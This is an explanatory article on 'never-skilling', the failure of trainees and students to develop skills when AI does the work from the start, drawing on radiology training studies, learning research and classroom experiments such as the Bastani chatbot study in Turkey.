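# Never-skilling: learning a skill with AI assistance from the start

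## How skills are learned, and why an unassisted baseline matters

Never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill because artificial intelligence (AI) did the work that would have built it. Writers on medical training use the word alongside the older term deskilling, which means losing a skill through disuse. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), a paper that draws lessons for hospitals from aviation, treats never-skilling as the more fundamental concern for young clinicians, who train while AI already does much of the routine work. Students and programmers who learn with capable AI are in a similar position.

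Suppose a radiology resident, a doctor in specialist training, has never read a chest X-ray without AI assistance. Every image she sees has coloured outlines around the suspicious areas and a suggested finding. She agrees or disagrees, then drafts a report for a senior radiologist to review. Her drafts are good, but nobody, including her, knows how good they would be without the AI. Her situation is realistic, because AI systems now assist with reading across virtually every type of medical imaging, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

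A resident's scores with the software on can't show how well she reads images on her own. Suppose the software alone reads 85 images in 100 correctly. A resident who accepts every mark will score 85, and so will one who ignores the marks and can read 85 in 100 correctly herself. Without the software, the first resident may be close to guessing, while the second will do as well as before.

Real studies have the same ambiguity. At a large hospital in Brescia, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight residents score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays: 50 images with no AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with the AI's scores always shown. When the AI was optional, the residents asked for it in 70% of cases. Agreement among them, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.665 without AI to 0.788 with AI on request and 0.813 with AI always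 shown, and their errors against an expert consensus fell. Savardi and colleagues count this as upskilling, but the gains were measured while the residents had the tool available. The tool was already better at the task than the average radiologist, so following it could reduce errors, and eight people who see the same suggested score will tend to agree whether or not they have learned anything.

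### How practice builds a skill

Learning to read scans takes practice as well as knowledge of disease. The learner looks at an image, commits to an answer, finds out whether she was right, and adjusts what she looks for next time. After enough rounds, she notices things she could not have picked out at the start. Waechter, Reading and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the medical student learning curve for ECG rhythm strip interpretation*, say that competence in reading heart tracings requires repeated practice and feedback, which most medical students probably do not get in any structured form. Exposure to cases is often not enough. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* makes this point about X-rays that trainees happen to see at the bedside. It recommends deliberate practice, the psychologist Anders Ericsson's term for focused work on one's own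 weaknesses.

*Prostate MRI learning curves* (Stegarescu, Burian and colleagues, 2025) tracked 14 trainees who had never read a prostate MRI as they each read 200. After entering a judgement on each scan, they immediately learned whether it matched that of the experts. Over the first 50 cases, their agreement with the experts on whether a suspicious lesion was present, and where, rose by about 24 percentage points among the radiology trainees and 30 among the urology trainees. It levelled off after 69 to 75 cases. By the end, the trainees agreed with the expert reference about as well as the experts had agreed with one another. The four urology trainees, who had no imaging experience, did as well by the end as the radiology trainees. Because every trainee got feedback, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback and how much from repetition.

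Recalling something also strengthens the memory of it. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on this effect. In one, some people studied a list of 40 words five times, while others studied it once and then tried to recall it four times. The people who had only studied recalled far more words after five minutes, but fewer after a week. By then they had forgotten roughly 75% of what they could recall at five minutes, compared with about 30% for the people who had practised recall.

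Even wrong answers can help. In another set of experiments, people had to learn loosely related word pairs such as "whale" and "mammal". Some had to guess the partner of "whale" before seeing it, and almost always guessed wrong ("ocean", "big"). They remembered the pair better than people who had simply read it. But Soderstrom and Bjork say that a difficulty doesn't help a learner who can't overcome it. A beginner who has no idea where to start on a scan gets little practice from staring at it, so the benefits of effort don't rule out all help.

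### Performance during practice and learning afterwards

Soderstrom and Bjork distinguish performance, which an instructor can observe during practice or just after it, from learning, the relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020), in *Mental Model of Human Learning*, define retention as keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer as applying it in situations that differ from training. For the resident, retention would mean reading scans well next year, and transfer would mean reading them well at a hospital with different scanners or no AI.

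Help can improve performance during training but reduce how much skill remains afterwards. In the experiment closest to the resident's situation, from 1968, people learned to track a moving target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Later studies found a similar pattern with a lever-positioning task and a two-handed coordination task. In cricket, a harness that corrected bowlers' technique improved it while they wore the harness, but had no lasting benefit over bowling without one. These are all motor skills, and physical guidance differs from a suggested diagnosis, so the results don't necessarily apply to reading scans.

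Learning can also happen without an improvement in performance. In a 1930 experiment, rats wandered a maze for ten days without reward and kept making errors. When they found food there on day 11, their errors dropped at once to about the level of rats that had been rewarded with food from the start. They had been learning the maze the whole time. So a trainee's assisted scores may understate what she has learned as well as overstate it.

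One explanation of these reversals is a theory that Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992, in which every memory has two properties. Retrieval strength is how easily the memory comes to mind now, and it determines current performance. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is connected to everything else the person knows, and it determines how slowly access fades. Practice adds less storage strength when retrieval strength is already high. Conditions that make the answer come easily therefore produce good performance at the time but small lasting gains. A learner who has half forgotten the material and has to work to recall it gains more, provided she succeeds.

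Learners are poor judges of how well they are learning. British postal workers who spread their typing practice over more days retained the skill better than colleagues who crammed, but were less satisfied with their training because they could see their slower progress. In another study, people learned painters' styles by studying either one painter at a time or several mixed together. Mixing led to better test results, yet even after taking the test, most participants said that studying one painter at a time had taught them more. The resident's confidence is therefore weak evidence of what she could do alone.

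### Two measures and two kinds of baseline

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without AI. An unassisted baseline is a record of what a person or group can do without AI, used for comparison.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, measured the same readers' sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, with and without AI.

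| Readers | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% |

The senior residents caught more cancers than the juniors with AI but slightly fewer without it, and the unassisted difference was small enough to be chance. A training programme that kept only the AI-assisted results would conclude that residents catch more cancers as they advance, which the unassisted results don't support. With AI, the consultants' lead over the juniors also shrinks from 11.6 points to 8.9.

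Experiments that take the AI away show that people can do better than those working alone while they have it, then worse without it, all within a single session. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults a series of fraction problems, some with a chatbot in a sidebar that already had the solutions. The people with the chatbot solved more problems while they had it. On three final problems without it, in the second and better controlled of two fraction experiments, they solved 71%, against 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found the same reversal among high school students using a standard chatbot for mathematics. The fractions test came minutes after the practice, so it measured unassisted performance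 rather than retention, and the adults could already do simple fractions before they began. To test whether a new skill has formed, a study needs beginners, a delay after practice and a final test without AI.

A baseline for one person is fairly easy to establish. In *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, Vaishya and Vaish (2026) propose periodic "AI-off" assessments, in which a trainee surgeon produces a diagnosis and a treatment plan before seeing any AI recommendation. They distinguish AI fluency (knowing how to use the tools) from AI independence (being able to practise safely when the tools are missing or wrong). A series of such tests would show whether a trainee's unassisted ability is rising, flat or falling.

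It would not show how high her ability should be by now. A surgeon who loses a skill has a drop in her record, but a trainee who never acquires it has consistently low scores, which could also mean that the task is hard. To tell the difference, she needs a baseline from people at her stage who learned without AI. The prostate study provides a small example, since its trainees read the scans with feedback but apparently without an AI reading aid. Another hospital could compare its own trainees at case 75 with the fourteen in that study, though so few people from only two hospitals make a weak standard.

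The two baselines also differ in how easily they can be replaced. Anyone can switch off the AI and test what the resident can do now, but that test doesn't show what she could have done had she learned without AI. Only people who did learn without it can provide that comparison. Once a profession has none left, it has to train some or rely on old records, which become less useful as scanners, diseases and the work itself change.

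### The argument in five premises

The worry about never-skilling reaches beyond the individual trainee to the people who will judge AI systems. It runs as follows.

1. **Independent skill forms through a person's own practice.** Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about operators of automated industrial plants, held that the knowledge needed to control a process develops only through use and feedback. Operators who get it only as classroom theory, she thought, will understand little of it and remember less.

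2. **Answer-giving AI, present from the start, replaces enough of that practice to stop the skill forming.** Answer-giving AI supplies the solution or the finished work. Vaishya and Vaish picture a resident who becomes highly proficient at verifying answers and never learns to generate one.

3. **Nothing later closes the gap.** *AI In Dental Education* (2026) describes students who advance through a whole programme on performance that depends on AI being available, and who graduate without the reasoning that a clinician needs.

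4. **Checking AI well requires the skill.** An experienced surgeon can test a recommendation against what she already knows, as Vaishya and Vaish put it, while a trainee may take the recommendation itself as the framework. Bainbridge had asked four decades earlier whether an unskilled operator could monitor an automatic system at all.

5. **Future evaluators will mostly be people who trained this way, and nothing else will preserve a baseline.** An evaluator is a person responsible for judging whether AI output or behaviour is acceptable. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day, with former manual operators as their monitors, were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

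The conclusion is that people will no longer have an independent standard for checking AI. Suppose that in twenty years the resident is the radiologist who approves new versions of the software. She compares its marks with her own sense of what an abnormal lung looks like, but she learned that from the marks of earlier versions. If the old and new versions share a mistake, she is likely to share it too, and her approval adds little to the software's own output.

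The argument depends on all five claims. If trainees catch up once they work without AI, they learn the skill late and the checks remain in place. If people can reliably catch errors in work they could not do themselves, a missing skill matters much less for oversight. And if hospitals keep even a small group of readers who learned to read images without AI, or good records of how such readers performed, other radiologists still have a standard to use, no matter how few of them could meet it alone.

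## Never-skilling, deskilling and mis-skilling told apart

Deskilling is by far the oldest of the three terms. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, a review of the medical literature by Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), credits the labour theorist Harry Braverman with introducing it in 1974 to describe the breaking up of skilled work into standardised tasks that need less expertise. In this sense, a job can be deskilled even if the people doing it never had the skill.

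Medical writers now usually use "deskilling" to mean a change in a person. Nine of the papers that Natali and colleagues reviewed define the term, all as a decline in existing skills. But some writers also use it for people who never had the skill. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) predicts that later generations of doctors will be more de-skilled than the first to work with AI, although they will have had fewer skills to lose. *Deskilling dilemma* counts a failure to develop the habits of lifelong learning as deskilling. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* warns about early-career doctors who fail to acquire essential skills but doesn't give the problem a separate name.

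Researchers who use one word for both problems can easily miss one of them. Natali and colleagues searched databases using eight terms that all describe loss, including "skills erosion" and "skills decline". That search would find a paper about skills that never form only if the paper also used terms for loss.

### Where the newer terms came from

Separate names appeared in the second half of 2025. In a review published in late August, Natali and colleagues discussed deskilling alongside "upskilling inhibition", which they define as the suppression of opportunities to develop new or advanced skills, especially among trainees, through over-reliance on AI. The same month, Abdulnour and colleagues published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on supervising learners who use AI. *AI as Teammate*, a 2026 paper on medical training by Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, lists that article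 among its sources for deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling.

Berzin and Topol used all three words in *The Lancet* on 18 October. They defined deskilling as loss of skills, mis-skilling as adopting errors or bias from AI, and never-skilling as failure to achieve competence, as quoted by Pakenham-Walsh (2025) on a health-information forum. In June 2026, Ke and colleagues at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore discussed never-skilling at greater length in *Nature Medicine*.

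Later writers disagree about who introduced the concept of never-skilling. The Medical Republic's *The GP AI learning dilemma* and *AI In Dental Education* both credit Ke and colleagues. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, says that Berzin and Topol introduced the three risks together, and that Ke and colleagues elaborated never-skilling for medical education. The dates rule out Ke and colleagues as the originators, since *Flight rules for clinical AI* used the term in January 2026 and BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* explained it on 2 April 2026. The article by Abdulnour and colleagues is the earliest of the publications that Tsim and colleagues list for the three failures, though people may have used the words in conversation before that.

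Tsim and colleagues treat upskilling inhibition as another name for never-skilling. The two overlap, but upskilling inhibition is a loss of opportunities to learn, and a trainee can lose some of these and still become competent. It also covers advanced skills, so it could apply to a specialist with twenty years' experience who never learns a new technique, whereas most writers on never-skilling are concerned with beginners' basic skills.

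### How AI might stop a skill from forming

Ke and colleagues propose three processes. Cottingham (2026) interviewed Nan Liu, a member of their team, and describes the processes in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*.

In never-skilling, the student fails to acquire competence because AI supplies the answers and the student never has to develop the reasoning. The BMJ article illustrates this with chest pain. In a study of about 42.6 million American emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% of patients had acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, and more than half had a cause outside the heart. A doctor therefore has to start by listing several possible explanations, called a differential diagnosis. If AI always writes the first list, the trainee practises comparing lists but not making one.

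The second process is poor calibration, where the learner doesn't know when to trust the AI's output and when to check it some other way. The third is weakening self-monitoring, which Ke and colleagues call metacognitive erosion. Students stop examining their own reasoning and no longer recognise when they are unsure.

Only the first of these explains how a skill fails to form, and Tsim and colleagues similarly call the other two downstream consequences. A trainee could badly misjudge the software and still read scans well without it. But the other two could prolong the skill gap, because someone who doesn't notice her own uncertainty has little reason to seek out practice.

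Tsim and colleagues add a route that begins with a sensible decision. A first-week student facing unfamiliar symptoms may know too little to attempt a diagnosis, so she asks an AI for one. That may do no harm at the time, but it becomes harmful if she keeps asking after she has learned enough to try for herself. They distinguish this from the more familiar mistake of handing over a task she could already have done with effort.

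Greengrass reports that Ke and colleagues draw on the expertise reversal effect, the finding that guidance that helps learners who lack the relevant mental framework can become redundant or disruptive once they have one. Taken alone, this finding is a reason to give beginners more help than experts. It supports keeping AI from beginners only if AI's help differs in kind from the guidance in those studies. *AI In Dental Education* reports that Ke and colleagues do make such a distinction, between AI that delivers answers and AI that prompts reflection and critique.

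They also have not shown the three processes at work in a hospital. Tsim and colleagues describe the account as a conceptual risk model, supported by signals from outside medicine, and say there is no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. Laurah Turner, who works on AI in medical education at the University of Cincinnati, told Cottingham that the field has no clean, matched comparison because nobody has done the research yet.

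### Exact definitions

"Failure to achieve competence" is a good short description of never-skilling, but it would also fit a student who never studied. An exact definition has to include what would have happened without the AI. For a given task and date, let *U* be a person's unassisted score, *C* the lowest score that counts as competent, and *N* the score she would have had by that date if she had trained without AI.

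- **Deskilling:** *U* has fallen, through disuse, below the person's own earlier unassisted score.
- **Never-skilling:** *U* is below *C*, the person has never reached *C*, and *N* is at or above *C*. The AI made the difference between becoming competent and not.
- **Mis-skilling:** the person gives wrong answers without AI because she earlier accepted an AI's errors as correct.

Here are four invented people, tested without AI on a task where 70 counts as competent.

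| Person | First score | Later score | Later score if AI had not been used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, an experienced doctor | 80 | 60 | 80 | Deskilling |
| Tom, a trainee | 30 | 45 | 80 | Never-skilling |
| Priya, a trainee | 30 | 45 | 50 | Not competent, with or without AI |
| Lena, a trainee | 30 | 72 | 80 | Competent, but 8 points lower than she could have been |

Ruth's own record shows that she has lost 20 points. Tom's record shows that he has improved from 30 to 45, but he is still a case of never-skilling, because matched learners without AI went from 30 to 80 in the same time. Priya's record is identical to Tom's, so comparing the two records won't show which of them AI held back.

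Ruth's record doesn't settle everything either, because the fall it shows might have another cause, such as harder cases in the second test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts a similar objection to the best-known study of deskilling, in which experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths during colonoscopies without AI after AI had become routine. The objection was that the patients before and after were different. Some forgetting is also normal. *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025) lists forgetting between training sessions as part of what to expect when surgeons learn over several months. One low score after a break is therefore weak evidence of deskilling, and a lasting decline is better evidence.

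Never-skilling is harder to establish because nobody can observe *N*. Tom can't learn the skill from the start both with and without AI, so researchers can only estimate *N* from similar people. These estimates support firmer conclusions about a group than about any one member.

Suppose a hospital randomly assigns trainees to learn with or without AI, then tests everyone unassisted. It finds that 90 in 100 become competent without AI, but only 40 in 100 do with it. Of the 60 in 100 who fall short in the AI group, at most 10 would have fallen short anyway. So at least 50 are cases of never-skilling, meaning they would have become competent if they had trained without AI. The number could be as high as 60, if the 10 who would have failed without AI all succeeded with it. The hospital couldn't be certain whether any particular trainee who fell short was one of these cases. It could also run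 this trial only while it was still willing to train some people without AI.

A model of how people learn might partly replace the comparison group. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who take over when AI fails, with separate rates for skill erosion and learning. It proposes estimating both from repeated tests without AI. Drops in scores after heavy reliance on AI would give the erosion rate, and gains after hands-on work would give the learning rate. An employer could then try to use Tom's learning rate to project how skilled he would have become with full practice. But learning slows down as people improve. The trainees who learned to read prostate scans stopped improving much after about 70 cases, so a projection from their first 20 would probably have been too high.

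Mis-skilling needs a different kind of test, because it concerns which answers a person gets wrong. Two trainees might each misread 40 scans in 100 on their own. If one trainee's errors follow no pattern and the other mostly repeats the mistakes of the software she trained with, only the second looks mis-skilled. An examiner could test people, without the software, on images it is known to misread, and see whether trainees who learned with it repeat its mistakes more often than people who never used it.

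By that standard, some of the evidence that writers cite for mis-skilling instead shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Greengrass sees mis-skilling in clinicians who abandon a correct first judgement after bad advice from AI. Tsim and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none, and in which the students' confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. In both cases, people erred while the bad advice was in front of them. It would be mis-skilling if the same people made the same mistakes later, without the AI.

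### Hard cases for the definitions

Some learners are only slow. Suppose a trainee who uses AI reaches 70 after thirty months, while similar trainees without it get there after eighteen. She meets the definition of never-skilling at month 24 but not at month 30. "Never" is too strong a word for her, and the definition works in her case only because it specifies a date. For a hospital, the sensible date is when she starts to work unsupervised. If she catches up before then, the AI has delayed her training, and the hospital may have had to supervise her more. If she catches up afterwards, her patients are at greater risk until she does.

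How a study matches trainees can also affect its result. AI may let a trainee get through more cases in a year, so she could learn less from each one and still know as much by the end of the year. A study that matched trainees by number of cases would then find harm, while one that matched them by months of training would not. Since training programmes last a fixed number of years, matching by time is usually more useful to a hospital.

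Other learners acquire one skill in place of another. Tsim and colleagues report an example from Ke and colleagues, in which surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned open surgery and don't need to. They lack a skill that earlier surgeons had, but they spent their training operating with their own hands and judgement, and became good at keyhole surgery instead. The missing skill can still matter, though, because surgeons sometimes have to turn a keyhole operation into an open one when it goes wrong.

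*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls this kind of exchange "restructuring": a doctor's core competence moves from memorising facts to validating and adjusting what the AI produces. The paper lists it alongside the three failures and a fourth path in which AI frees doctors for harder work. *AI In Dental Education* similarly describes a "differently skilled" clinician, but requires that she already have the foundational knowledge and be able to reason independently. Without that condition, the label could excuse almost any gap in skill. Tom's supervisor could say that Tom has exchanged reading scans for supervising software that reads them. This is a real exchange only if Tom can supervise the software without being able to read the scans, and he may not be able to, whereas the keyhole surgeons can use their new skill without the old one.

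Greengrass argues that never-skilling can also affect experienced doctors, who are still beginners with conditions they haven't met before. Doctors keep forming illness scripts, which are organised mental pictures of how particular diseases present, throughout their careers. If AI names a disease before a doctor has tried to work it out, she may never form the script for it. Greengrass calls this script-level never-skilling.

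The damage would be hard to see in ordinary exams. If a test of 100 cases includes two of a rare disease, a doctor who misses both can still score 98. This is why the definitions above apply to one task at a time. Greengrass also suspects that the damage would be concentrated in the cases that matter most, because doctors probably ask for the most help with unfamiliar and ambiguous cases, which also teach the most. He presents this as an untested proposition.

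For Greengrass, the mechanism depends on whether the doctor makes an attempt before the answer arrives, so a colleague who answers too quickly can have the same effect as AI. But unlike colleagues, who are not always free, software can answer on every case.

### Whether a missed skill can be learned later

The argument about future evaluators assumes that the gap never closes, so it matters whether Tom could still learn what he missed. Tsim and colleagues think deskilling is the most straightforward of the three to remedy, at least in principle, by bringing back the practice that AI displaced. People sometimes go further and claim that a skill that never formed may not be learnable later, whereas a forgotten one can be recovered.

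Some evidence supports the first half. Greengrass cites memory research in which people relearn material faster than they would learn it fresh, even when they can no longer recall or recognise it. Psychologists call the difference "savings". If a list took 20 minutes to learn the first time and takes 8 minutes a few years later, the savings are 12 minutes, or 60%. One explanation, from the Bjorks' theory, is that disuse mostly lowers retrieval strength, which practice can restore, and leaves much of the storage strength in place.

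Greengrass uses this to propose a way to tell the two conditions apart. Suppose Ruth's score keeps falling until it reaches 45, the same as Tom's. A single test can't distinguish them. But if both then practise on the same cases without AI, Ruth should recover quickly, while Tom should improve more slowly. Greengrass also expects a doctor whose skill is fading to start confusing similar diseases early on, favouring the more familiar one. That sign is less useful for telling Ruth from Tom, because beginners also confuse similar diseases.

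Greengrass's relearning prediction is plausible but untested, and it extends findings about memory to clinical judgement. It may also underestimate Tom, who has gained 15 points and looked at a great many scans. Like the rats that learned a maze before they had any reason to show it, he may know more than his unassisted score suggests. A fair test would include a third group of complete beginners. If Tom learned faster than they did, his years with AI would have made the skill easier for him to learn, even if Ruth still overtook him.

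Tom could also be slower to learn than the beginners, who have never seen a scan, if he has absorbed the software's mistakes along with its correct answers. Tsim and colleagues point to research suggesting that unlearning is harder than learning from scratch, because a person has to suppress the wrong idea before they can learn the right one.

None of this shows that people can't learn a missed skill later. Every beginner learns without a head start, and doctors are already adults when they begin to specialise. In the prostate study, for instance, the urology trainees caught up with the radiology trainees. The trainees were learning one narrow task, and their results don't show how a 50-year-old radiologist would do. Still, their progress makes it hard to believe that a person who misses a skill at 25 can't learn it at 30.

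The obstacles may be more practical than mental. Those trainees had expert feedback on every scan. A qualified doctor who wanted the same would need time away from patients, a set of cases with reliable answers, and an employer willing to let her work slowly without AI. She would have to repeat this for each task she had never learned.

Someone would also have to notice that Tom needs the practice. Tsim and colleagues suspect that never-skilling is less visible than deskilling, because assessments that assume earlier competence test for deterioration. Tom's scores have only gone up, so neither he nor his supervisor has an obvious reason to arrange the practice.

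## Classroom experiments: higher practice scores, lower test scores

A school can estimate how AI affects learning by giving it to some classes and not to others, then testing everyone without it. Bastani and colleagues ran such an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school pupils and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils who practised without AI, but 17% lower on the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI.

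### The Turkish experiment

The more detailed figures come from the 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Its main percentages match the published ones. The experiment took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023. About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions each, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

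In every session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. The pupils then worked through practice problems and, finally, sat a closed-book exam without laptops. For each exam problem, the teachers had written a practice problem on the same idea, so a pupil who understood the practice had a good chance of doing well in the exam. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades, and independent graders marked both.

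Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes used their textbooks and notes, without devices. In others, each pupil had a laptop with GPT Base, a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base's instructions included the current problem and directions to tutor the pupil, but nothing prevented it from giving the solution.

The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window but had much longer instructions. These included the correct solution, common mistakes, and an order never to reveal the full answer. In one problem, pupils had to find the equation of a line through a given point and parallel to another line. If a pupil had made no progress, GPT Tutor was instructed to begin by asking what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

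The school assigns students to its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions. They left the honours classes, which are not filled at random, out of the main analysis. The table gives the average score without AI and, for each chatbot, that average plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

| Practice condition | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
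| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised the practice average of 28.4 by 13.7 points, the 48% gain. GPT Tutor raised it by 36.1 points, or 127%. On the exam, GPT Base lowered the average of 32.1 by 5.4 points, the 17% loss. This drop is about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread.

The size of the exam loss is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 1 point to about 10. A simpler comparison of averages, which the researchers had committed to before the experiment, gives a loss of 3.5 points, or 11%. Other versions of the analysis give between 4 and 7 points. All of them show a loss, so it is more certain that scores were lower than that they were lower by 17%.

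For GPT Tutor, the estimated change in exam scores was −0.4 points, with a margin of error from roughly −3 to +2. This range rules out both a large harm and a large benefit. The result also rules out laptop distraction as an alternative explanation for the GPT Base result, because the GPT Tutor classes had laptops too.

Practice scores also understated the differences between pupils. Both chatbots narrowed the spread of practice scores within a class, and GPT Base helped pupils with lower grades the most. On the exam, the spread was as wide as in classes without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the weaker pupils were catching up.

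### Wrong answers or missing effort

Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the pupils' most common request, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time, and used the right method but made an arithmetic error 8% of the time.

The lower exam scores could therefore have two causes. Pupils might have learned wrong methods from the chatbot (mis-skilling), or they might have copied its answers, right or wrong, and missed the practice. The better results with GPT Tutor don't show which explanation is correct, because GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and didn't give them to pupils.

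The pairing of practice and exam problems allows a more direct test. If wrong methods had misled the pupils, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice partners GPT Base usually got wrong. The chatbot's errors did hurt on the practice problems, where pupils often ended up with the wrong answer. On the paired exam problems, Bastani and colleagues found no clear effect of wrong methods, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of up to 11 points on an exam problem whose partner GPT Base always solved by a wrong method, compared with one it always solved correctly.

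The AI's errors provide better evidence that pupils were copying. Pupils knew arithmetic fairly well, so they should have caught arithmetic errors more easily than errors in method. Yet both kinds of error lowered practice scores by about the same amount, as we would expect if pupils wrote down whatever appeared on the screen.

The chat logs fit this too. In the fourth session, 62% of pupils' first messages to GPT Base about a problem either asked for the answer or repeated the question. By then, the most common first message to GPT Tutor was the pupil's own attempt at an answer. GPT Tutor did not give away solutions, and over the four sessions pupils apparently stopped asking for them.

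### What a more accurate chatbot would change

Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023. This improvement may already have removed most of the harm if the model's errors caused it, but not if students' copying did.

The working paper's estimates allow a rough calculation. For a given problem, let *L* be the share of GPT Base's answers with a wrong method and *A* the share with an arithmetic slip. The estimated effect of GPT Base on the exam score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then:

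−0.035 − 0.029*L* − 0.099*A*

The actual averages, *L* = 0.42 and *A* = 0.08, give −0.055, almost exactly the loss the researchers measured. If the chatbot never made errors, both shares would be zero and the loss would be 0.035, about two-thirds as large.

That estimate is weak evidence by itself. Its margin of error runs from a loss of almost 9 points to a gain of almost 2, so a perfectly accurate chatbot might do no harm. The problems that GPT-4 could solve reliably may also differ from the others in ways that affect learning.

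The same calculation gives a clearer result for practice scores. GPT Base raised them by about 14 points on average, but by an estimated 36 points on problems where it made no errors. A chatbot that always gave correct answers would therefore have widened the gap between assisted and unassisted performance, because it would have raised practice scores much more, with at best an uncertain improvement in what pupils could do alone.

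Pupils might also treat a reliable chatbot differently. GPT Base made mistakes, so they had some reason to check its answers, even if few did. A pupil whose chatbot is always right will get full marks on practice problems by copying, and may see no reason to work without it before the exam.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which pools the results of earlier studies, found no significant difference by model version, although ChatGPT-4 reasons better than ChatGPT-3.5. The paper's tentative explanation is that coursework rarely needed more than the older models could do. That can't be true of the Turkish problems, which GPT-4 got wrong half the time, so the finding doesn't show whether model quality mattered there.

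### What the pupils thought they had learned

In a short survey after each exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base did not think that they had performed worse or learned less than pupils without AI, although their scores were lower. Pupils who had practised with GPT Tutor thought that they had done better than pupils without AI, although their scores were no higher.

The survey also asked pupils how many minutes of an exam lasting about half an hour they would give up to have the AI's help. The GPT Base group would give up about two minutes more than pupils who had practised without AI, and the GPT Tutor group almost four minutes more.

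The pupils seem to have judged their learning by how practice felt, like the postal workers who preferred the typing course that taught them less. Their high practice marks would have reinforced that impression. A pupil who does well in practice, feels that she learned as much as usual and then does badly on the exam can easily conclude that the exam was hard. She is unlikely to blame the chatbot, so she is unlikely to use it differently next time.

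### Ordinary homework over several years

In Turkey, researchers supplied the AI and pupils used it for a few hours. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examined what students did outside any organised experiment. It used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics, covering 3.2 million attempts to learn a topic.

The records don't show who used AI, so the researchers compared two types of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but this is much harder when they have to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

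Over the next eleven quarters, relative time on word problems fell by 31.3% in high school courses, 26.9% in college courses and 9.0% in middle school courses, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. One likely reason for the larger drops among older students is that they do more of their work unsupervised.

The researchers checked this with a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use. When students took the test unsupervised, they also sped up on word problems, by 11.6% relative to graph problems, but when they were supervised in a test centre, they did not. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they would have sped up there too.

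Rismanchian and colleagues then asked whether students still knew the material. They analyzed 6,698 answers from supervised tests, using only questions the platform had picked at random, regardless of how well the student was doing. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% over the eleven quarters. If 60 students in 100 had answered correctly before, a fall of that size would leave about 53. The margin of error is wide, from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. In unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85%.

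These opposite movements are weaker evidence that AI is responsible than the researchers believe. They consider the evidence strong because a change in the curriculum or a weaker intake should move both sets of scores in the same direction. But students who use AI during an unsupervised test will raise the unsupervised scores, whatever has lowered the supervised ones. For example, if students' reading had got worse after the pandemic, supervised scores on word problems would fall, because these probably need more reading than graph problems. AI use would then hide the fall in tests taken at home.

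The shorter study times make AI the more likely explanation. But they come from a different set of students, so the researchers can't link any student's study habits to a later test result. The researchers acknowledge this, and that they never observe AI use directly. Four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the think tank FutureEd points out that the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

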